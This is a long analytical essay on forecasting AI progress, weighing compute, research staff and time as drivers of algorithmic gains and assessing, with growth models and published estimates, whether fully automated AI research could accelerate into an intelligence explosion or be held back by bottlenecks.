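Compute, staff and time have all increased together, so it is hard to tell which of them drove AI progress, as with a technology whose production grew steadily. If algorithms have improved about 3.5-fold a year, which is Whitfill and colleagues' central estimate, that improvement could depend on time alone, on compute (with each 1% of growth bringing about 0.9% of progress), or on staff (with each 1% bringing about 2.7%). These explanations fit the past equally well but give different long-run forecasts.

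| What drives algorithms | Yearly improvement if compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold | Yearly improvement if staff numbers stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 3.5-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Compute | 1.9-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Staff | 3.5-fold | Eventually none |

The figure of 3.5 is very uncertain, with a 95% range from about 1.9 to 37. Estimates of software progress in other studies range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, according to the newsletter. Its writer helped produce a much-cited estimate of about threefold a year, using a statistical model in which software quality depended only on the date. He acknowledges that this assumed every laboratory had equally good software at any given time, and Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

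Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this progress came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without the main innovations of that period. Together, the innovations cut compute by a factor of only 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Including other researchers' estimates for innovations the team could not test still left the total below 100.

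They then looked at how the savings changed with scale. Around 2017, developers began to replace LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text one piece at a time, with transformers, which today's language models use. In the experiments, a transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending the curves to 2023 compute budgets gives a saving of 352 times. A change in how developers balanced model size against training data contributes another factor of 3.7 at that scale. Measured in logarithms, the two changes account for 88% of the progress that the researchers could explain.

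"Algorithmic progress" can therefore continue for years without any new algorithm. A laboratory that adopted transformers in 2017 and then only bought more computers would have moved further and further ahead of what LSTMs could do with the same compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that models of one fixed design, trained with ever more compute, appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs. The same models have a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer, so by that comparison they make no progress. A historical rate of algorithmic progress means little unless the forecaster states the baseline.

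If this is right, much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress over time is an effect of growing compute, and would slow down if compute growth did. It also makes the second equation in Whitfill and colleagues' model less plausible as a description of how research works, though the forecast may still hold. In their model, compute is used to run experiments that discover better algorithms. In Gundlach and colleagues' account, larger training runs get more out of existing algorithms. Both predict that a compute slowdown would slow algorithmic progress. They differ on whether a laboratory would make faster algorithmic progress if it spent ten times as much on experiments but kept its training runs the same size.

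The evidence for this account is still thin. The largest savings come from extrapolating results from tiny models to training runs about 100,000 times larger, as the newsletter points out, so a modest error in the slope would change them greatly. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test the effect of better data, and they left out reinforcement learning and everything after 2023, so their results can't explain the recent acceleration.

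Anthropic's recent progress shows how hard these causes are to separate, even with inside information. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated in November 2026 that the company's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI systems doing research, but Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Anthropic's spending and its use of AI in research rose during the same year, and METR had to redact some of its key evidence.

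### When the curve and the model disagree

A forecaster who doesn't know which cause is at work can still work out what each would imply. The following table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 and shows when the horizon would reach a working month (167 hours), which takes 3.8 doublings. The last column assumes that the growth rate of compute halves immediately and that the horizon's growth slows in proportion, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

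| Past trend | If compute keeps growing at its old rate | If the growth rate of compute halves |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months (2019–2025) | Spring 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Doubling every 89 days (since 2024) | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |

If the trend depends only on calendar time, the middle column is correct whatever happens to compute. The choice of past trend matters about as much as the assumption about compute, and the starting point is uncertain too. If the true horizon in February was 5.3 hours, the spring 2028 date moves about eight months later, and if it was 66 hours, the date moves about 17 months earlier.

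The curve and the compute model give similar forecasts for the next year or two if companies' compute grows as OpenAI projected in 2025. A short-term forecast can therefore extend the trend, as long as its range covers both past rates. Beyond 2028, extending the trend assumes either that compute will keep growing at its old pace or that another driver of progress will take its place. Defenders of curves may well be right that a new driver will appear, since reinforcement learning did recently. They should then present the forecast as a bet on a new driver, and also give the date they would forecast without one.

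The same applies to research labour. A forecast of "a one-month horizon by spring 2028" is hard to assess until 2028. People can start checking it next year if it states its assumptions, as in "a one-month horizon by spring 2028 if compute keeps quadrupling each year, and by mid-2030 if it only doubles, with AI adding little to research". They can compare the growth of compute with each assumption, and look for signs that AI systems are adding research labour faster than companies could hire it.

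## Whether automated AI research speeds itself up

AI systems could add research labour far faster than companies can hire people, and each improvement in AI could then enlarge the workforce that makes the next one. In 1965, I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Later versions of the argument are more careful. They usually suppose that the number of computers stays fixed, to find out whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating, and they need three premises:

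1. AI systems can do all the work that AI researchers do.
2. Better AI software provides more research labour from the same computers.
3. Research labour grows fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

Good took the last of these for granted. If it is false, automation still speeds up research at first, but progress then slows again.

### The automated workforce

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that AI systems can do research. The best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, and in some situations they are better than experts at predicting which ideas will work. One automated pipeline generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main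 conference. But OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced staff can complete. If the recent trend measured by METR continues, AI systems will handle months-long research projects by mid-2028.

This is good evidence that companies will automate much more of their research. It is weaker evidence that they will automate all of it, because months of routine work may be easier to automate than a day spent deciding what to work on. METR's failure to get useful new evaluations from AI models also suggests that routine work is easier to automate.

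If AI systems reached expert level, there could be millions of them. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of research tests, AI systems generated about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers.

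The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need about as much computation to run as today's systems. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, says that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand people. The AI workforce would still grow as the software became more efficient, so the extra computation would delay the speed-up rather than prevent it.

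### When better software supplies the researchers

The standard growth equation is dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ, where A is now the quality of AI software and E is research effort. In the past, companies increased E by hiring people and buying equipment. Chan and colleagues suppose instead that AI systems do all the research and that E = kA, where k is a constant.

The justification for this assumption depends on what A measures. If A measures how efficiently a trained system runs, doubling it lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. If A measures how efficiently a developer can train a system, doubling it produces a more capable system rather than more copies. E = kA then holds only if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable.

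Substituting kA for E gives:

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·(kA)^λ = k^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g_A = k^λ·A^(λ−β)

Growth now depends only on the level of the software. With β positive, there are three cases:

- If λ is greater than β, r is above 1 and growth speeds up as the software improves.
- If λ equals β, r is 1 and growth continues at a constant rate.
- If λ is less than β, r is below 1 and growth slows down.

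Eth and Davidson illustrate this with AI researchers that write papers, using the same arithmetic as for the chip designers who ran on their own chips. If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, each takes longer than the one before. If it requires only 1.5 times as many, the doublings get faster, because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

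Progress can be fast even when r is below 1, because r shows only whether progress accelerates after AI takes over the research, not how much automation speeds it up at first. If full automation immediately shortened the doubling time to one month and r were 0.7, each doubling would take about 35% longer than the last, but the software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year.

The value of r also cannot stay above 1 forever, because software will eventually reach physical and computational limits. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) expect frictions to bend such a growth curve into an S-shape long before it reaches infinity. They add that nobody knows when those frictions would start to matter in AI research.

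### Estimates from human research

The parameter r is the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Researchers can estimate it before AI takes over the research, because it also describes how much human effort has improved software.

Eth and Davidson rely mainly on Epoch's analysis of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to reach a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated a median r of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, but Eth and Davidson consider these less relevant to the most advanced AI.

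Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured effort in three fields of AI by counting published papers. For OpenAI, they combined growth in staff with growth in computing power.

| Software | Measure of research effort | Central r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | Papers | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
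| Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| OpenAI's models | Staff and computing power | about 0.95 | – |

All three central estimates based on papers are above 1, but two of the ranges include values below 1. The estimate for OpenAI uses Ho and Whitfill's figures for 2022 to 2025. The company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its computing power about 3.7-fold. If computing power is given two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software improved about threefold a year, slightly slower than effort grew.

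Neither measure of effort is very good. Counting papers about language models leaves out ideas adopted from other fields, such as residual connections from computer vision. Counting OpenAI's staff and computers leaves out the academic research that its staff read. Ho and Whitfill think that effort in universities probably grew more slowly than in companies. If so, including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r.

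The measure of progress matters at least as much. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each field, so they assumed a constant rate. Chan and colleagues use a faster rate, with software quality doubling every 4.5 months, or improving about 6.3-fold each year. With the same growth of effort at OpenAI, that rate would give an r of 1.6 instead of 0.95.

These studies also share authors and some of their data, so their agreement adds less confidence than independent results would. They make it plausible that r is above 1, but not much more likely than not.

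### Seventeen months or four years

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress could accelerate after full automation. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and then reason as follows:

1. λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
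3. Growth becomes ten times as fast after log₂(10)/0.39 doublings, or about 8.5, which they round up to nine.
4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) months, or about 17.

A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. By the same formula, all the doublings after the ninth, however many, would take less than two more months in total. This can't be right, so the formula must stop applying at some point, possibly well before the ninth doubling.

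The result changes completely if λ is slightly below β. The table holds β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, and varies only λ.

| λ | r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for nine doublings | Pace afterwards compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 11 times |
| 1.01 | 1 | 100% | 40.5 months | the same |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 104% | 48 months | 0.7 times |
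| 0.47 | 0.46 | 146% | more than 23 years | 0.03 times |

The value of r in the third row is well inside most published ranges. In that case, software would still become about 500 times better in four years, but progress would slow throughout. The last row divides λ by three, the correction Ho and Whitfill suggest if a fixed supply of computing power holds back experiments. That correction would put all of their estimates of r below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power, and their two ways of fitting the data gave opposite answers.

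Even if r is 1.39, the figure of 17 months depends on the separate values of λ and β, which are much less certain than their ratio. Ho and Whitfill describe a λ above 1 as unrealistic, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, but they hope the ratio is still roughly right. With that ratio, the pace becomes ten times as fast after about 23 months if λ is 1 and β is 0.72, or after about 44 months if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.36.

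The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace. Millions of AI researchers would presumably speed up the first doubling too. If that doubling took one month, every other time in the calculation would shrink in proportion, and progress would become ten times as fast in about four months.

### Progress that depended on more computing power

All of these estimates come from years when companies were rapidly buying more computers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on this growth in computing power, since some methods save much more computing power in large training runs than in small ones. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone would happen without that growth.

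A fairly small correction would change the conclusion. Because r is the growth of software quality divided by the growth of effort, removing a tenth of the measured progress also removes a tenth of r. An r of 1.39 falls below 1 if more than 28% of the progress depended on growing computing power. For language models alone, where r is 1.89, the share would have to exceed 47%. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on older language models make shares of this size plausible, although their largest savings are extrapolated from very small models.

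Chan and colleagues reply that other omissions make estimates of r too low. Most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better ways of using tools. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which one such improvement often raised performance on a particular task as much as using five times the training compute. More capable AI researchers might also contribute more than the formula assumes, because many mediocre researchers may never find what one exceptional researcher would.

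These are good reasons to think the estimates miss some progress. They are a weaker answer to the objection, because the missed improvements came while computing power was growing and may have depended on it too. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this directly, for instance by giving research teams randomly sized computing budgets and comparing their software progress.

### Separating efficiency from capability

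The formula E = kA treats better researchers as equivalent to more researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore divides AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks.

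In Tadepalli's model, software could drive an intelligence explosion only if AI's capability and its computing efficiency both improve fast enough. If AI could do half of all research tasks and needed very little computing power, people would still have to do the other half, and their work would soon limit overall progress. Under Tadepalli's baseline assumption about how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. Greater capability alone isn't enough either, because if AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computers have to spread their work across more tasks.

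Each part has its own version of r. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the continuously compounded yearly growth rate of software efficiency, 0.92, by that of research labour, 0.86. This gives 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and assumes that an AI system can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. He attributes just under half of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to computing power. This gives a figure of 3.45 for capability, far above 1.

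Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges in the published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He stresses that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges are rough and describe past research. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. The explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

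Separating capability from efficiency is an improvement, because it shows that acceleration doesn't strictly require full automation and that impressive new abilities aren't enough to produce it. The capability figure is less trustworthy than the efficiency figure. A researcher may take ten minutes to decide which experiment to run, yet an AI system with a 12-hour time horizon might decide badly. If many short tasks need such judgement, people will remain necessary for longer than Tadepalli's model implies, and capability could be the obstacle after all.

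The efficiency figure may also be too high. Tadepalli uses growth in companies' staff to measure growth in research labour, but AI systems were already doing some of the research by the end of the period. Counting their work would make research effort grow faster, and at the top of his range for that growth, efficiency returns fall to 0.8.

### Rising spending and falling test gains

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) claims that existing evidence already refutes the idea of an intelligence explosion. Yearly spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi argues that if AI were starting to improve itself, each gain should take less human effort and computing power.

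The test scores can't support this. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as systems approach that limit. If systems began 2021 with about 52% of the answers wrong and then eliminated 31% of their remaining errors every year, they would gain about 16 points in the first year and 3.6 in the fifth. El Louadi's figures therefore match a constant proportional rate of improvement.

If the spending figures mostly reflect research, they show that the cost of progress has risen. This is consistent with the argument for acceleration, which already assumes that improvements get harder to find. With Chan and colleagues' values, each doubling would take a workforce of constant size about twice as long as the last. Progress accelerates in their calculation because the workforce grows, and before 2025 it grew mainly because companies hired people.

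El Louadi also presents a graph in which AI progress follows a smooth line from 2012 to 2025, with no sudden acceleration. He says he calculated this line by combining the growth of computing power with a known relationship between computing power and performance. The line would therefore be smooth whether or not AI had begun to improve itself.

His claim that human researchers devised every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025, and that no AI system had kept improving itself without them, is better supported. It is a good reason to reject claims that an intelligence explosion had already begun. But AI systems weren't doing most of the research in those years, so it isn't evidence of what will happen when they are.

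### What AI companies report

More recent evidence comes mostly from the companies themselves. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. AI also handled 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026 with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1% in March. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that AI is speeding up its work, but it says "We are not there yet" about AI developing its own successor fully autonomously.

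To calculate the 26%, Anthropic divided its research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings. Even if the figure is accurate, research hasn't necessarily sped up by 26%. In Tadepalli's model, if AI could do only that 26% of the work, unlimited AI labour would multiply research output by slightly more than two at most. AI also helps people with some of the other 74%, which would raise that limit, but the work AI completes still needs some supervision, which would lower the limit.

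The amount of code is an even less reliable guide. A note by METR (2026) on Anthropic's figures lists several reasons why code output could rise much more than useful research. AI may write longer programs to do the same thing. It may also write a lot of code that nobody would have bothered with before and that is worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Some researchers may produce code this way simply because they enjoy it.

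Anthropic's estimate, published with its Mythos model, was that AI had made its overall research progress "well short of" twice as fast. Anthropic also said that a doubling would require AI to help its staff about ten times as much as it did then. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this second claim, which it takes to mean that staff would have to work about 40 times as fast. It guesses that five times would be enough, and the METR note's guess is 3.5 times.

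These guesses imply values of λ, which measures how strongly progress responds to extra labour when nothing else changes. If doubling progress takes 3.5 times as much research labour, λ is about 0.55. If it takes five times as much, λ is 0.43, and if it takes 40 times as much, λ is 0.19. All three are far below the 1.40 underlying the 17-month figure. They suggest that any acceleration would build up more gradually, but they don't show that r is below 1, because β could be low too.

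On these estimates, the initial speed-up could also matter more than the feedback. If automation increased research labour a thousandfold, progress would almost immediately become about 20 times as fast with a λ of 0.43, and nearly four times as fast with a λ of 0.19. These figures extrapolate from a guess about modest changes in labour to an enormous one, so other obstacles could easily reduce both.

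Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tested whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. Without assuming full automation, they asked how much a 1% improvement in software changes the speed of further improvement, adding the effect of ideas getting harder to find to the help from better AI. If the total is more than 1%, progress accelerates without extra staff or computers. Under full automation with E = kA, this condition is equivalent to λ > β.

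They apply the test using Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks on a single scale. By their calculation, each point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate from companies' reports of their engineers' productivity that each point has raised it by about 9% since the first coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% per point compounds to a 2.4-fold rise in productivity, short of the fourfold rise that the threshold requires.

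On this evidence, the feedback is real but too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues add that it has been getting stronger, so it could cross the threshold soon. In a separate note published by METR (2026), two of them describe the calculation as "very loose" and a first draft. The 9% is also partly self-reported, and engineers may misjudge their own productivity.

The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic after October 2025 also doesn't show whether automated AI research speeds itself up. Even if METR is right that AI doing research caused most of the increase, AI could have raised the pace once without making it keep rising. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to see whether progress kept speeding up while spending on staff and computers grew no faster than before.

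Little of the necessary information is public. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that the evidence comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. Cunningham and colleagues list the information that would help most, including how fast software efficiency is improving inside each company and how each company divides its research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems. With those figures, outsiders could estimate r for the companies that are automating their research, instead of inferring it from papers on image recognition.

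## Steps that more research effort does not shorten

Automated research speeds itself up if r is above 1 and extra research effort keeps producing faster progress. But some steps in research take a fixed time however many researchers there are, and others need computers, materials or measurements that more thinking cannot supply. If those steps limit progress, the yearly rate could stay close to its old level even if research labour grew a millionfold. This is the strongest modern argument for the calendar reading because it gives a reason why a trend might follow the calendar, rather than relying only on the smoothness of the curve.

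### What one slow step does to the whole

Suppose a 100-day research project consists of 80 days of reading, planning, programming and analysis, and a 20-day laboratory experiment. If AI does the first part 100 times faster, that part takes 0.8 days and the whole project takes 20.8 days, which is about 4.8 times faster. Even if AI did the first part instantly, the experiment would still take 20 days, so the project could be at most five times faster.

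The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is:

speed-up = 1/(1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the share of the original time that gets faster, and S is how many times faster it gets.

| Share of the work that gets faster (f) | Speed-up if that share goes 100 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |

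The formula implies a maximum rate of progress, but that maximum may be far above the historical rate. Progress would stay within 10% of its old rate, however fast AI became, only if AI could speed up no more than about 9% of the work. A forecaster who accepts the formula and still expects the old rate to persist must believe that the steps AI can't speed up already take nearly all of the time.

### When one input can replace another

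Amdahl's law assumes that no task can stand in for another. Economists use the terms "substitutes" and "complements" to describe how far one input can replace another. Gas and electric ovens are substitutes because a bakery can replace one with the other. Bakers and ovens are complements because once every oven is full, another baker adds almost nothing.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and adding more of one can raise output without limit even if the other stays fixed. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the fixed input limits total output. The following table uses the standard formula with equal weights on labour and computing power, and keeps computing power fixed.

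| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 100 times the labour | Research output with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times |

Modest increases in labour wouldn't reveal this difference. With 10% more labour, research output rises by about 5% in all three cases.

### Tasks that AI doesn't do

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies this reasoning to a laboratory with a fixed budget. (Charles Jones, who introduced the standard growth equation, is a different economist.) In the paper's model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it does, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks between tasks.

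He measures the strength of bottlenecks with a parameter θ (theta), which determines how the results of separate tasks combine into progress. If θ is 1, progress depends on their ordinary average. When two tasks each produce 1 unit, raising one of them to 1,000 raises the average from 1 to about 500. If θ is −1, progress depends on the harmonic mean, which is close to the smallest values, and the same change raises it only from 1 to about 2. Amdahl's law also uses a harmonic mean. A θ of −1 is equivalent to an elasticity of 0.5, the measure used in the last table.

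In one of Jones's examples, θ is −1 and a third of the research budget pays for machines, including computers and laboratory instruments. This is roughly the share of American research spending that doesn't go on labour. The machines then become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, and progress becomes only 2.25 times as fast. The arithmetic has two steps:

1. When the laboratory divides its budget in the best way, a third of the spending corresponds to a third of the time in Amdahl's law. Removing that third makes progress 1/(1 − 1/3), or 1.5, times as fast.
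2. The laboratory no longer needs to spend a third of its budget on machines. It can spend the whole budget on human tasks instead of two-thirds of it, which makes progress another 1.5 times as fast.

If AI improves only half of the machines' work, because better software can't replace a microscope or a particle accelerator, the total falls to 1.44. Giving AI more of the tasks that people do now raises the limit much more.

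| Share of current human research tasks that AI takes over | Highest possible speed-up with infinitely productive machines |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

On these assumptions, progress can become ten times as fast only if AI takes over at least slightly more than half of the tasks that people do now. Above that threshold, the required gain in productivity falls sharply as AI takes over more tasks. Machines have to become about 100 times as productive if AI takes over 60% of human tasks, but only about ten times as productive if it takes over 80%.

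These results depend heavily on θ. Jones uses −1, which is about the median of the separate estimates for hundreds of scientific and technological fields in an earlier study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. That study compared teams of different people, so it is good evidence that a weak member holds a team back, but weaker evidence about how well extra thought can replace an experiment.

Jones also points out that computers already do arithmetic far faster than people. His computer takes a minute to work out a statistical result from a large dataset that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. Speeding up one narrow task therefore does little to speed up a field. AI that could also choose the questions and design the studies would remove many more bottlenecks.

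The limits also differ by field, since drug development and particle physics need far more experiments than pure mathematics or software design. Jones suggests measuring the differences with tests such as PaperBench, which splits the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately gradable tasks. Researchers could vary the work put into some tasks and see how much the overall result changed.

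### Automation that keeps advancing

The ceilings in the last table apply when AI's share of the tasks stays fixed. In Jones's example, the ceiling is inversely proportional to the square of the share left to people, so if that share halves every year, the ceiling quadruples every year. Progress could then keep accelerating even though people were always the bottleneck.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of several connected research sectors. Better software helps people design hardware, for example, and better hardware speeds up software research. Higher output also funds more research. Growth accelerates if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Bottlenecks don't change this result if automation advances fast enough.

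In one simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. A singularity here is a point at which the model's output becomes infinite, as in Roodman's model. The simulation illustrates how weak feedback in many sectors can add up to an acceleration that no single sector would produce.

Automation may not advance fast enough, because the last few tasks may be the hardest to automate. They might require judgement that AI lacks or physical work that robots do badly. If AI never learned to do the last 5% of human research tasks, the ceiling in Jones's example would stay at 900 times the original pace, which would still allow progress far faster than the historical rate.

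### Computing power for experiments

AI research needs computing power as well as labour. Cunningham and colleagues list three places where a shortage could hold it back: running experiments, running the AI systems that do the research, and training the next model. Some models of automated research leave out computing power. Tadepalli, for instance, considers only how well AI labour replaces human labour.

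To measure whether research labour can replace computing power, Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 yearly observations from four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper compared with researchers' pay over those years, and the companies' response contains information about how they use the two. Write K for research computing power, H for staff, w for pay and p for the price of computing power. In their basic version, the equation is:

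log(K/H) = constant + σ·log(w/p)

The slope σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. The estimate is 2.58, which means that when pay rose by 1% relative to the price of computing power, companies used about 2.6% more computing power per employee. On this estimate, the two are strong substitutes, and a shortage of computing power would not stop an intelligence explosion.

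Whitfill and Wu's other version counts experiments instead of computing power. A small experiment may not show what will work in the largest models, so researchers may need larger experiments as those models grow. They therefore divided research computing power by the amount needed to train a leading model, and estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour without extra experiments would produce no progress.

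The same history can make computing power and researchers look like either substitutes or complements, depending on how computing power is measured. Suppose a laboratory keeps 100 researchers while computing power becomes ten times cheaper, and it uses 100 times as much. Measured in raw computing power, the laboratory has switched heavily to the cheaper input, so the two look like substitutes. But if a leading model now takes 100 times as much computing power to train, the laboratory can run only as many near-full-size experiments as before, and each costs ten times as much. If it could easily replace experiments with thought, it would have cut back on them. It didn't, so experiments and labour look like complements.

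The estimate near zero is less reliable than it looks because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power. They assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption also fixes the number of near-full-size experiments each company could run, and they wanted to measure the effect of that number. They acknowledge that this version of the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

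The higher estimate is also uncertain. It falls from 2.58 to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of computing power. Whitfill and Wu describe the alternative results as qualitatively similar, but a fixed supply of computers eventually limits progress when the estimate is below 1. They also counted all employees because they couldn't separate researchers from other staff.

If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when λ is greater than β, the same condition as when labour is the only input. If σ is below 1, extra labour soon stops helping, and progress can accelerate only if β is negative, meaning that each improvement makes the next easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then have been enough for an intelligence explosion.

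### How many researchers can work at once

Even with enough computers, a field can use only a limited number of researchers at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, make the changes and test them, usually several times over.

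Most growth models allow for some duplication by setting λ below 1, but they still assume that progress could be arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. Trammell instead caps effective research effort at the amount that people or AI systems can divide up, coordinate and put back together with today's tools. Better tools raise the cap. For instance, an accurate simulator would let the factory's engineers test many changes at once.

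Forecasters can learn little from past data about the ceiling on useful research effort if effort was always below it, as Trammell thinks it usually was. Suppose a field had 1,000 researchers 40 years ago and their number grew by 7% a year, as effort in chip research did. It would now have about 15,000. Its history would look the same whether it could usefully employ 100,000 researchers or ten million. If AI then supplied ten million, effective effort would rise about sevenfold with the lower ceiling and nearly 700-fold with the higher one.

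AI companies have grown faster than this, but they have added thousands of people, while automation might add the equivalent of millions. Forecasters therefore can't tell whether progress would accelerate just from an estimate of r based on these companies' past growth. They also need to know how quickly the ceiling rises.

The standard growth equation shows how quickly it would have to rise. Suppose that each doubling of AI software quality produces q doublings of the ceiling, and that the ceiling limits research. The growth rate of software quality is then proportional to A^(λq−β), so growth accelerates only if λq is greater than β. With λ at 1 and β at 0.72, one of the pairs of values consistent with an r of 1.39, there are four possibilities:

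- If q is at least 1, the ceiling keeps up with the AI workforce, and the usual result holds.
- If q is between 0.72 and 1, progress still accelerates, but more slowly.
- If q is exactly 0.72, automation can raise the growth rate, but it then stays constant.
- If q is below 0.72, growth slows down.

Trammell gives two reasons for the ceiling in AI research. Some calculations in training runs and experiments have to wait for earlier ones, so adding computers allows more experiments at a time but doesn't make each one faster. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work. AI systems could be much better at this than people, and Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling substantially, but only once.

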